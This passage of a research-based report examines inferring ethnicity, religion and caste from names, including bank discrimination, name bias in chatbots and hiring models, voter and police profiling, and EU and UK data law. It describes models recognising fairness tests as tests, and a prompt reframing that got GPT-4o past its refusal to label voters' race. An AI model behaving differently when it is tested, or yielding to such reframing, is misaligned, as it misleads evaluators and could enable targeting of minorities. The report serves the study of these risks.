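`flag = surname.lower().endswith(("ian", "yan")) and city == "Glendale"`

This rule needs no census table, training data or probabilities. Without the second condition, it would flag people with these surnames wherever they lived. The rule could check every application, including those no employee reads, and the bank would not have to discipline anyone for missing one. But an investigator can read a line of code, whereas spoken instructions leave a record only when somebody is careless.

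A machine-learning model could learn the same rule without anyone programming it. If a bank trained a model on these employees' past decisions, the examples would include many people with Armenian surnames whom staff had refused. A model given surnames might learn to refuse similar applicants, and one given only addresses might learn to refuse people in Glendale. The members of Congress asked what Citibank had changed in its "algorithmic screening for names associated with various ethnicities", but their question is not evidence that the bank had used such screening.

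Either way, a bank that knowingly used such a rule would be treating people differently because of their national origin. The CFPB's 2026 rule on unintended disparities does not make that legal.

### Two kinds of victim

A suffix rule can harm people even when it identifies their ancestry correctly, as with an Armenian American named Petrosyan who lost a credit card because of the rule. It can also harm people it misidentifies, such as someone with the surname Bryan or Christian and no Armenian ancestry, since those names also end in -yan and -ian.

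The redress payments suggest that the second group may have been sizeable. Vought wrote that Citibank sent cheques to 573 people, and that more than 100 of them were not Armenian, including people named Bryan and Christian. If so, at most about 83% of the recipients were Armenian. (In the end 447 people cashed their cheques and shared about $1.37 million, or roughly $3,065 each.)

Vought cited these figures as proof that the CFPB had overreached, because money went to people whom the discrimination had not affected. But it could have affected people without Armenian ancestry. If an employee refused Bryan a card because his surname ends in "yan", he was refused for the same reason as Petrosyan. Vought would be right if the bank had refused Bryan for something unrelated, such as unpaid debts, and the CFPB had then counted him as a victim because of his surname. This is plausible, since most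 Americans would recognise Bryan as an English name, though the line of code could not distinguish it from an Armenian one. In that case the error was in the remedy, not the bank's decision. The count of non-Armenians may also be a guess from names, which would miss a man named Christian whose mother is Armenian.

Better accuracy would help only the second group. A more accurate tool would not have flagged Bryan, whose name is not Armenian, but it would still have flagged Petrosyan. It could also have flagged Armenian Americans whom the suffix rule missed, such as a woman who took the surname Smith when she married.

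### Adverts that suggested an arrest record

The Citibank employees set out to identify Armenians, but other systems treat people differently by name even though nobody designed them to infer anything from it. In an early example from online advertising, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google adverts. Companies selling public records advertised against such searches. Some of their adverts were neutral ("Looking for Trevon Jones?"), while others hinted at a criminal past ("Trevon Jones, Arrested?").

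Searches for first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, produced adverts suggesting an arrest 81 to 86% of the time on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. For names given mostly to White babies, such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the ranges were 23 to 29% and 0 to 60%. The overall difference was smaller than these examples suggest. On the site with more adverts, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an arrest advert. Some names also went against the pattern. Dustin, a mostly White name, brought up arrest adverts 81% of the time on one site and every time on the other.

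The adverts appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name, so an employer looking up an applicant could become suspicious of someone who had never been arrested. The advertiser said that it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. If that is true, the difference came from how Google's system chose among the texts. The system may have favoured whichever version people clicked on most, and so reproduced the prejudices of the people searching, but Sweeney could not establish the cause. The results cover one advertising product more than a decade ago.

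### ChatGPT and its users' names

Chatbots may have access to a user's name when answering a question that has nothing to do with it. ChatGPT, for example, can store a name from an earlier conversation. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested whether a user's name changes the chatbot's answers. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. They then used a second language model to judge whether the differences reinforced a harmful stereotype.

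One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A pair of answers would count as a stereotype if the woman's was about education and the man's was about engineering. But ChatGPT can also vary its answer at random, even for the same person. To cancel out this variation, the researchers subtracted the number of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the number that reinforced it.

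Across random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but staying below 1% for the others. The main character's gender tended to match the one suggested by the user's name. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of answers by gender or race.

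They also compared four models before and after the later stages of training, when developers steer a model towards preferred answers. Bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after these stages. This suggests that models learn associations with names from their training text, and that developers can suppress much of the resulting bias without removing names.

The findings on race are weaker because the second model's judgements of racial stereotypes agreed less with those of human raters. The method covers only the first answer in a conversation. It cannot detect unequal treatment of people who write differently, because each pair of answers responds to the same message. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on OpenAI's private data, but the company still runs a test of this kind and includes one in the *GPT-5.6* system card.

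### Language models that screen applicants

Employers now use software, including language models, to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers (cited in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The ruling does not establish that the claims are true or that names played a part. Experiments can isolate the effect of a name by changing only the name on an application.

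#### Callbacks for matched applicants

Gao and colleagues adapted a method that economists have long used to test human employers. In the largest such experiment they cite, with about 83,000 applications to big American companies, employers were about 1.6 percentage points more likely to contact applicants with distinctively White names than applicants to the same company with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model's output was "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

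GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, two favoured them by margins that were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points.

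The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias in their models first reversed the gap and then moved it towards zero. The evidence for a change over time is thin, since only one model dates from 2023. The names may signal class as well as race.

The average gap understates how often the name mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three points. But an error in someone else's favour does not help an applicant whom the model rejected under one name and would have accepted under another.

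#### Ratings and rankings by 2026 models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency medical care, the models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, either between White names and Black, Hispanic or Asian names or between men's and women's names. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

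For yes-or-no decisions, the difference between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. On a five-point scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, which might reflect a small real advantage or chance. The design was less sensitive for rankings of loan applicants and patients, so it could have missed modest penalties in those rankings.

Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by about a tenth of a place. No measured difference between demographic groups was larger, but the data did not establish that the order effect was truly larger.

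The models could also detect when they were being tested. When the researchers showed them four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal rankings in such a test are weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, so the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications to disguise the comparison. The models then mentioned being tested unprompted only 2% of the time, and the results still showed no significant racial gap.

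Together, the two studies give little support to the claim that current models generally penalise Black applicants for their names. They are weaker evidence about particular products, which may run older models or use instructions that nobody outside the company has tested.

#### Choosing between two first names

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (October 2026) used a more artificial task in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave small models that run on a user's own computer a sentence with a blank, such as one about somebody celebrating a 45th birthday, and asked which of two first names fitted better. The abstract mentions six models, but the tables list five, with 60,000 responses each.

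The models more often chose names that were female, more common in the 1980s than in the 2010s, popular, and associated with White people. Of these four traits, gender had the largest effect and race the smallest. Name length, measured in the pieces into which a model splits text, made no apparent difference. A name's position mattered far more than any of these, since the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second.

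The paper's conclusion that every model leaned towards White names conflicts with its results table, where the race effect is slightly reversed for two of the five. Some preferences are also good guesses rather than prejudice, such as choosing a name from the 1980s over one from the 2010s for a person turning 45. It is more troubling that one model chose female names more often for a sentence about fighting with a spouse, and older names for one about becoming a director. The study shows that small models have such associations, but not that these would affect a choice between two full applications.

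### What deleting names does and does not fix

Removing a race or gender field from an application does not prevent any of this, because the name carries much of the same information. Citibank's employees, for example, needed only surnames and addresses to infer applicants' ethnicity.

Deleting the name as well removes its direct effect on the decision, including any advantage a model gives Black or female names, as equal treatment requires. How much of a gap between groups this closes depends on what else in the application suggests the person's gender, ethnicity or origin.

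For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Work history, education and skills were the same in all 12 versions of a résumé. Salary estimates averaged 0.98 to 2.82% higher for the men's versions than for the women's, depending on the model and on the kind of recruiter it was told to imitate. Telling the models to act as a senior expert with training in fairness did not eliminate the gap in any of them.

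The men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as name. Women's résumés used words such as "understanding" and "people manager", and men's used words such as "technical" and "technical lead". To measure the effects of name and wording separately, the researchers swapped them on 300 résumés. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

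| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Words typical of men's résumés | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

Removing the name, title and pronouns might close more than half of the gap for DeepSeek, about a third for Llama and Mistral, and probably none for GPT-4o-mini. Deleting only the name would achieve less, since "Mrs" or "she/her" would remain. These estimates come from résumés that the researchers filled with stereotyped language, so the wording may matter less in ordinary ones. Real applications can also reveal ethnicity through the languages an applicant speaks or membership of a society for Black engineers. An employer could delete those details too, but they may be relevant to the job.

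It also matters whether the name is removed before or after a model reads the résumé. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries for recruiters, changing only the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary gave facts about the applicant's experience, and a fourth assessed their fit for the job. The first name was absent from 99.6% of the summaries, and none included a surname or a gendered pronoun. The facts were largely the same whatever the name, but the assessment sometimes changed. In one example, a model credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

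The researchers then had two of the four models score applicants from the assessment alone. When they compared two versions of the same applicant at a typical pass mark, one version passed and the other failed in 9 to 10% of cases. With the original résumés, names included, this happened in 3 to 6% of cases. No ethnic group or gender consistently gained, so an audit that compared group averages would have found little wrong. An employer who hides names from recruiters but lets a model read them first may therefore still let names affect decisions, in a way that is harder to notice.

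Removing names from the applications would leave much of this instability in place. Between 72% and 88% of the applicants whose assessments changed sharply with a new name also received sharply different assessments when the researchers ran the same name twice. Nghiem and colleagues suggest treating differences between identical runs as a warning sign. An employer can run each application twice and have a person review those with conflicting results, without guessing anyone's ethnicity.

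In lending, someone has to see the applicant's name to check their identity and credit history, but a different person can approve the card. Separating the two jobs would have made Citibank's rule harder to apply. Reviewers could still have refused everyone in Glendale, though, which would have hurt many Armenian Americans and their neighbours.

Deleting names would make such discrimination harder to find. The investigators in the Citibank case could compare refusal rates because the bank still had the surnames, and auditors who use BISG need them too. A lender or employer can keep names for audits in a separate file that the people and programs making the decisions cannot access.

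## Surveillance and targeting by inferred ethnicity or religion

Citibank's applicants had at least chosen to deal with the bank. Political parties, police and immigration agents have also sorted people by name, and most of those people did not know it.

### Ten million British voters

Before the 2019 general election, the UK Conservative Party bought onomastic data, meaning personal attributes estimated from people's names. The party added estimates of country of origin, ethnic origin and religion to the records of 10 million voters, according to The Independent's *Conservative Party ‘illegally collected ethnicity data on 10 million voters’*. The supplier almost certainly used software to process that many names. Parties get voters' names and postcodes from the electoral register, so nobody had to ask voters for this information.

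The purchase became public on November 11, 2020, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, published an audit of the political parties. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, notes in *10,000,000 voters racially profiled by Conservatives* that other parties had done similar things but stopped in 2018 because of concerns about data protection law. The ICO recommended changes but did not call the ethnic profiling unlawful in its audit.

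A month later John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, asked the data minister, John Whittingdale, why his party did this. Whittingdale replied that the ICO had commented on all the parties and had found no breach of the law (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2020).

Nicolson then questioned the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, at a hearing on January 26, 2021. According to the transcript, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021), Denham first said that the ICO had recommended deletion because the party had no legal basis for collecting the data. When Nicolson pressed her, she said, "It was illegal to collect the ethnicity data." UK law protects religion as strictly as ethnicity, but Denham called only the collection of ethnicity data illegal.

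The next day Nicolson asked for Whittingdale to withdraw his claim. The Deputy Speaker answered that ministers should correct inaccurate statements, but that it was not the Chair's role to decide whether this one was inaccurate (Hansard, *Wednesday 27th January 2021*, 2021).

By then the party had deleted the data. Denham told the committee that she would have ordered the deletion if the party had refused, and described her approach as "engagement first, enforcement second". The party told The Independent that it complied with data protection law and had taken the ICO's feedback into account.

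Campaigners objected that no penalty followed. Open Rights Group asked what would be serious enough for enforcement if profiling 10 million voters by race and religion was not. The group's director, Jim Killock, added in Computer Weekly's *Conservatives broke data law to racially profile millions* that the ICO still had not explained what parties could and could not do.

The campaigners are right about deterrence. The party bought the data before an election and deleted them afterwards. A party that expects only a request to delete the data can use them for a whole campaign and then delete them.

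Denham objected to collecting the data at all, whether or not the guesses were right. If the supplier got the religion of one voter in ten wrong, the party's files listed the wrong religion for a million people and the right one for nine million who had never told the party what it was.

### Motel guests in Washington State

Immigration agents in the United States have picked out Latino-sounding names from motel guest lists. From 2015 to 2017, seven Motel 6 locations in Washington State gave the details of about 80,000 guests to agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who had no warrant. *Motel 6 prohibited from providing guests’ private information to ICE*, by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, which investigated the disclosures, describes the routine at two motels in Everett. Agents arrived early in the morning, asked for the day's guest list, circled the Latino-sounding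 names and went back to their vehicles. They later returned and arrested at least nine guests from the two motels.

Besides names, the lists gave agents dates of birth, room numbers, licence plates, and driving licence, passport and green card numbers. Some motels printed the lists in advance, along with a form for the agents to sign. One motel in Everett handed over its list about 228 times in 225 days, according to *Motel 6 provided guests’ personal information to law enforcement without warrant*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

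The agents were presumably looking for people without permission to be in the country, which a name cannot show. Like the Labour Party in Auckland, they made two inferences, from a name to an ethnicity and from the ethnicity to a legal status. The first inference was probably right for most of the names they circled. But they could have circled a Latino guest whose family had been American for generations as easily as a recent migrant, and they would probably have missed a guest named Smith who had overstayed a visa.

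As a result, a man who had stayed one night to wrap Christmas presents for his four children was detained in the car park and deported within days. Agents detained another man, who had lived in the country since he was a year old, while he was getting milk for his baby from his car. They released him after six days, but his employer had replaced him, and he was out of work for several months.

Washington's attorney general sued Motel 6 in January 2018, arguing that the chain had violated its guests' privacy. He also argued that it had discriminated by national origin, because it knew how the agents used the lists. Motel 6 settled in April 2019 for $12 million without admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2019). More than $10.25 million of that went to guests, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The chain paid another $7.6 million to settle a class action in Arizona, where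 it had done the same thing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Washington v. Motel 6*).

Under the settlement, Motel 6 may no longer share guest information anywhere in the country without a warrant, unless someone is in imminent danger. This restricts access to the guest list but does not stop agents from circling names on a list they get some other way.

### "Clan crime" in North Rhine-Westphalia

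Police in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, use surnames to produce official crime statistics. Every year since 2019 the state's criminal police office has published a report on "clan crime", by which it means crime by members of extended families of Turkish-Arab origin with ties to Lebanon or to the Mhallamiye, an Arabic-speaking minority. The edition covering 2023, LKA NRW's *Clankriminalität* (2024), explains how the office counts these offences. It searches the police case database for offences with at least one suspect who

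- has one of 118 listed surnames, and
- is a German, Lebanese, Turkish or Syrian national, is stateless, or has no established nationality.

Regional units that analyse organised crime chose the surnames. The search found 4,213 suspects and 7,000 offences for 2023. About 52% of the suspects were German citizens.

The statistics do not match the police's own definition. Under that definition, an offence counts as clan crime only if belonging to the clan connected the offenders, encouraged the crime or made it harder to solve, and if the offence was significant for the phenomenon. The search checks neither condition. It also treats a shared surname as enough evidence of the family or ethnic tie the definition requires. A man with a listed surname whom police suspect of drunk driving would therefore count, even if he had never met anyone else on the list. Of the 7,000 offences counted, 714 were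 traffic offences.

LKA NRW concedes that its surname search includes people whose cases would prove unrelated to clan crime if examined, and misses clan members with other surnames. Relatives may also spell their surname differently, or use both a Lebanese and a Turkish one. To reduce false matches, the office leaves out surnames that are especially common in Muslim countries. It warns that not everyone with a listed surname is a criminal, and that police must assess each case individually before acting.

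Several other features make the totals hard to interpret. They count suspected offences, regardless of what investigations later found. Police suspected 2,993 of the 4,213 people, or 71%, of only one offence that year, while the 216 people suspected of five or more accounted for over a quarter of all the offences. Offences rose by 6.5% from 2022, but the office had added two surnames and further spellings to its list, so some of the increase may reflect the longer list. The number of violent public disturbances with a recognisable link to clan crime stayed at five, out of 41 disturbances in 2023.

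The totals also cannot show whether people with these surnames are suspected of crimes unusually often, because that depends on how many of them live in the state. The Bundestag parliamentary question *Umfang und Potenzial der Clankriminalität in Deutschland* cites a police estimate from Lower Saxony that the clans have 200,000 members. That estimate does not give the number living in North Rhine-Westphalia, so dividing the state's totals by it would not give a rate.

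The violence that police describe is real. In April 2023, two brothers from one of these families beat a policewoman to the ground during a traffic stop and broke a colleague's wrist. Police have good reason to investigate relatives who help one another commit crimes or intimidate witnesses. But they identified the brothers from a patrol car's video and witnesses, not from their surname.

Alongside the statistics, police have pursued a policy of large, publicised raids on shisha bars, betting shops and gaming halls, bringing tax, building and trade inspectors with them. The parties in Germany's federal coalition have also promised a tougher fight against clan crime. Readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much the surname search contributed to the raids or to this promise.

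If police replaced the surname list with a perfect family tree, they would stop counting unrelated people who share a name and start counting relatives who had changed theirs on marriage. But they would still count the man suspected of drunk driving if he were a distant cousin of a gang member. More accurate labels would correct who belongs to the family, but police would still attribute each member's offences to all of them.

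### What language models can infer

The Conservatives needed a supplier, the motel agents had to read each name themselves, and the German police relied on local knowledge of 118 surnames. Language models reduce the need for all three. The table shows how well Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the models Dasanaike tested, inferred race, religious sect and caste. The samples contain equal numbers from each group, so a method that works well only for the majority group scores poorly.

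| What the model inferred | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Race, Florida voters | 83.8% | 68.2% for BISG; 78.0% for BISG with first and middle names |
| Race, North Carolina voters | 83.5% | 68.9% for BISG; 78.4% for BISG with first and middle names |
| Religious sect, Lebanese voters | 66.5% | 14% for random guessing among seven sects |
| Caste category, landowners in Bihar, India | 75.3% | 25% for random guessing among four categories |
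| Caste category, village heads in Rajasthan, India | 57.7% | 25% for random guessing among four categories |

The model's lead over BISG is smaller than the gap between the headline figures. In the abstract of his January 2026 paper, Dasanaike compares "up to 84.7%" for language models with 68.2% for BISG, but the two figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from a test on 300 voters, on whom BISG scored 79.8%. Because the model saw full names, the fairest comparison is with the version of BISG that also uses first and middle names, and the model's lead over that version is five to six percentage points.

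The results from Lebanon and India matter more for surveillance because no ready-made tool existed before. Accuracy depended on how distinctive a group's names were. In Lebanon, the model correctly classified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 86% of Shia voters, but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. In Bihar, it correctly classified 93% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the groups once called "untouchable", because many have surnames that indicate caste, such as Paswan or Chamar. In Rajasthan, where such surnames are less common, the figure was 56%.

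The model also distinguished Scheduled Caste members of India's parliament from Scheduled Tribe members, who come from Indigenous communities, with 99.2% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the test had only two possible answers and covered only 131 people. All of them hold seats reserved for one of the two groups, so the model's training data may already have included information about them.

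Dasanaike also estimated the make-up of whole electorates. The model put Yezidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State massacred in Iraq, at 1.0% of voters in Armenia, compared with 1.2% in the census. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in this estimate. In the January version, Dasanaike used samples of 500 to 1,000 names per country, so 1% was only five to ten people. The model almost entirely missed Indigenous Costa Ricans, who mostly have Spanish names.

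### From a public voter roll to a list of people

Profiling an electorate requires a list of names, a way to link names to groups, and enough labour or computing to process the list.

A list of names is often easy to get. Dasanaike worked with complete voter rolls from six countries, and copied those of Uganda, Nepal, Armenia, Chile and Costa Rica from election commissions' websites or online archives. Voter rolls usually also show roughly where each person lives.

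Linking names to groups used to be difficult outside the United States, because few other governments publish the tables that BISG needs. Some, including those of France and Turkey, do not collect such data at all. Dasanaike writes that language models circumvent "these barriers". This helps researchers, but one reason not to record people's ethnicity is to prevent misuse of the record, and that protection is weaker if anyone can estimate ethnicity from names.

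Labelling 10 million people would cost a few thousand dollars at the price Pipal and colleagues paid to classify North Carolina voters and other names. It can cost even less with a very small model that runs on an ordinary computer. Dasanaike trained one on about 1,200 names labelled by Gemini, and its accuracy on American voters rose from 7% to 76%, about the same as BISG's on that test. The method worked less well for Lebanon, where the best of three small models reached 65% on a test in which Gemini scored 75.5%.

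A small local model also removes one of the few obstacles to profiling. A company that runs a commercial model can train it to refuse to infer ethnicity or religion, or notice that a customer is sorting millions of people by religion. Nobody can do either when the model runs on the profiler's own machine.

Refusals are a weak obstacle because a different prompt can avoid them. When Dasanaike gave GPT-4o a bare request with a name and location, it declined or gave an unusable answer for 1,842 of 2,000 Florida voters. When he told it that it was an expert in American names and listed the permitted answers, it gave a usable answer for all 2,000.

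A profiler could then check the guesses one at a time. Dasanaike gave the names of 108 local officials in the United States to an AI agent with web search, and the agent found published accounts of race for 105. It would find less about private citizens, but many people mention their religion or community online.

Dasanaike discusses the risks of using the method in research. He warns that sending names to a commercial provider may breach data agreements, recommends local models instead, and notes that biased associations may disadvantage people with atypical names. He does not discuss a government or militia using the method to find people. His privacy advice would make such use harder to detect, because running the model locally hides the user's activity from the provider as well as the names.

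### When greater accuracy does more harm

In most of the uses described so far, wrong guesses cause at least part of the harm, so a more accurate tool helps. But greater accuracy makes the harm worse when someone uses the tool to find members of a group in order to hurt them.

Suppose a militia has a list of a million people, 20,000 of whom belong to a religious minority, and attacks everyone a tool flags. The table compares two tools.

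| | Rough tool | Accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the minority it finds | 50% | 95% |
| Share of everyone else it wrongly flags | 2% | 0.5% |
| Minority members attacked | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| Other people attacked | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| Total attacked | 29,600 | 23,900 |

With the accurate tool, the militia attacks fewer people in total but almost twice as many members of the minority, because the tool identifies most of the half that the rough tool missed. Someone who judged the tools by the number of people wrongly labelled would call the accurate one a large improvement.

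Accuracy also matters if the militia can reach only 1,000 of the people on its list. About 340 of those 1,000 would belong to the minority if it used the rough tool, and about 795 if it used the accurate one. A more accurate tool makes a small force more dangerous because the force spends less time on people misidentified as members of the minority.

The 4,900 outsiders wrongly identified as members of the minority suffer the same attack as actual members. If the militia cares little about harming outsiders, it may lower the tool's confidence threshold to find more of the minority, even though it would also attack more outsiders. A more accurate tool would also add victims by identifying more members of the minority.

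When these labels are used for targeting, the groups the model recognises best are most at risk. In Lebanon, the model almost always recognises Armenian Orthodox voters, so they would be the most exposed to someone hunting for members of a sect. It misses two-thirds of Greek Catholics, which would protect them from such targeting but disadvantage them in a study that used the labels to measure discrimination.

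A tool's inaccuracy is a poor safeguard. A persecutor with the rough tool still attacks 10,000 members of the minority, along with 19,600 other people. A persecutor also doesn't always need a tool. Lebanon's voter roll already records each person's sect, so inferring it from names would add nothing for anyone who has the roll. Inference adds most when the available list doesn't record the attribute, as with a leaked customer database, a payroll or a school register.

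The argument also depends on how people use the labels, which accuracy alone does not determine. The researchers who studied American tax audits used inferred race only to measure a disparity. A developer who publishes a more accurate tool helps both researchers like these and militias that target people by ethnicity or religion, and usually cannot control who uses it.

### Whether software changes anything

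Defenders of these tools can reply that software adds little to an existing danger, because people have always been able to infer ethnicity or religion from names. The ICE agents needed only a pen, and Citibank's employees needed only the last three letters of a surname. Where sects or castes have lived side by side for generations, neighbours often know each other's sect or caste without looking at a name. Dasanaike compared the models with statistical methods, not with Lebanese or Indian readers, who might well do better.

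The argument that software adds little to what people can do by hand is strongest for governments. Reading 10 million names at two seconds each would take one person nearly three years of full-time work, but a hundred clerks could finish in seven working days. A state that wants to persecute a minority can employ that many clerks, and it often has official records that are more accurate than guesses from names, so banning the software would do little to stop it.

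It is much weaker for small groups and for outsiders. A handful of extremists could not spend three years reading a voter roll, but they could run a program on it overnight. People reading the names also need local knowledge. A foreign intelligence service or a company abroad may have nobody who can tell a Druze name from a Sunni one, but a single model knows something about names from Lebanon, Uganda and Nepal. That knowledge is uneven. Five other models that Dasanaike tested on Lebanese names were right for only 45 to 56% of people.

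Scale also changes who comes under suspicion. The agents in Everett could circle only the names of people who had stayed at a motel the agents visited, but a program can check everyone on a register, including people who have given no reason for suspicion.

When people do this work by hand, there are also witnesses. Motel 6's practice became public because a Phoenix reporter wrote about it, and investigators for Washington State's attorney general then interviewed several people who had worked at the motels. The daily visits also required staff to print lists and agents to sign forms. Someone who runs a local model on a copied voter roll can do so without involving a clerk who might object or informing the election commission.

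## What data protection and AI law say about inferred traits

European and UK law give extra protection to data about ethnicity and religion. A guess from a name can receive that protection even when the name alone does not, whether or not the guess is right. For example, the Conservative Party could legally hold voters' names, but the Information Commissioner told MPs that collecting estimates of their ethnicity was illegal.

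### Article 9 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about identifiable people in the EU, and the UK kept a version of it after Brexit. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing" someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing data. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. Lawyers call these special category data.

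Gender is not one of the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, so a tool that only sorts people into men and women normally falls outside that article. ICO's *What is special category data?* mentions a possible exception, because data about gender reassignment may reveal something about a person's health. Even when Article 9 does not apply, the tool's guesses are still personal data and must meet the GDPR's ordinary standards of fairness and accuracy. Most of the ethical literature on guessing traits concerns misgendering, which the strongest legal protection mostly does not cover.

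Article 9 also has exceptions. To use special category data, an organisation needs a lawful basis, as it does for any personal data, and must also meet one of ten conditions. The ICO's *Special category data* lists these conditions, which include explicit consent, data that the person has made public, substantial public interest, and research and statistics. The last two also need a basis in law. In the UK, substantial public interest covers 23 purposes, including equality of opportunity or treatment. An auditor looking for discrimination may therefore be able to infer ethnicity lawfully, but has to identify a condition before starting.

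### A partner's name on a Lithuanian website

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that a court case began when the authorities penalised someone for not filing a declaration. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled on August 1, 2022 (C-184/20).

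A reader who sees that a male declarant's partner is called Jonas can infer that the partner is a man, and from that the declarant's sexual orientation, even though the partner's name is not sensitive in itself. The Court had to decide whether Article 9 covers information that someone must infer in this way.

Article 9's wording left room for doubt because it refers to data "revealing" ethnicity or religion but "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, observed that "revealing" fits information a reader has to deduce, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The CJEU declined to treat the two groups differently. It pointed out that the GDPR defines data "concerning health" as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. It held that publishing data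 liable to indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

The reasoning applies at least as well to ethnicity and religion, for which the text already uses the word "revealing". Taken literally, it would cover almost any list of names, including a school register. But the Court was considering publication on the open internet and a fairly strong inference, and it did not say how strong the link between a name and a trait must be.

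The Court used similarly broad language in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a social network that links users' visits to other websites with their accounts processes special category data if this "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed".

### The UK test of intention

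The 2022 ruling came after Brexit, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes, so it does not bind UK courts. The ICO accepts that many surnames suggest an ethnicity or religion, but it does not require organisations to treat every name as special category data. Article 9 applies if an organisation

- intends to infer something about one of the special categories, or
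- intends to treat someone differently because of such an inference.

An organisation's confidence in an inference does not affect whether it counts as special category data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* reports that, under the ICO's earlier guidance, an inference made with "a reasonable degree of certainty" counted and an "educated guess" did not, although deliberate profiling counted at any level of confidence. The ICO dropped the certainty test in April 2024, saying that its underlying policy had not changed. The old test would have worked badly for names because it would have given more protection to people with distinctive names than to people with ambiguous names such as Lee, whom software is more likely to mislabel.

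#### Three uses of one customer list

In the UK, the names and addresses a shop keeps to deliver customers' orders are not special category data, and the ICO gives a customer database as an example. In the EU, the literal wording of the 2022 ruling leaves some doubt, but French guidance reaches the same practical result as the UK's. *Mesurer pour progresser vers l'égalité des chances* (CNIL and Défenseur des droits, 2012), a guide for employers by France's data protection authority and its official rights defender, treats surnames as a normal part of a staff file and applies the stricter rules when someone analyses them to determine origin.

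The shop then runs the list through a tool that adds each customer's probability of being South Asian. The list now contains special category data because the shop set out to infer ethnicity, even if most scores are vague and nobody uses them.

In the third case, a shop employee picks out everyone named Patel or Singh, without using a tool or scores, and posts them a Diwali offer. This also falls under Article 9 in the UK, because the shop is treating people differently based on a religion or ethnicity it has inferred. A publisher that wrote to every Patel to sell a history of the surname would not need to infer anything beyond the name. The two mailing lists could be nearly identical, so a regulator would need other evidence of the sender's intent. That evidence can be hard to get. Citibank's trainers, for example, told staff not to put their surname rule in writing.

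The ICO's test of intention also works poorly for systems that nobody designed to infer ethnicity, because it may not apply to them. In Sweeney's study, for example, adverts suggesting an arrest appeared more often beside names associated with Black people, possibly because the system had learned from clicks. EU law is better placed to cover such a system. The Law Society of Ireland's *Data protection and consent* describes an Advocate General's opinion, apparently from the Meta case, under which Article 9 would apply whatever the organisation intended.

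### Wrong guesses

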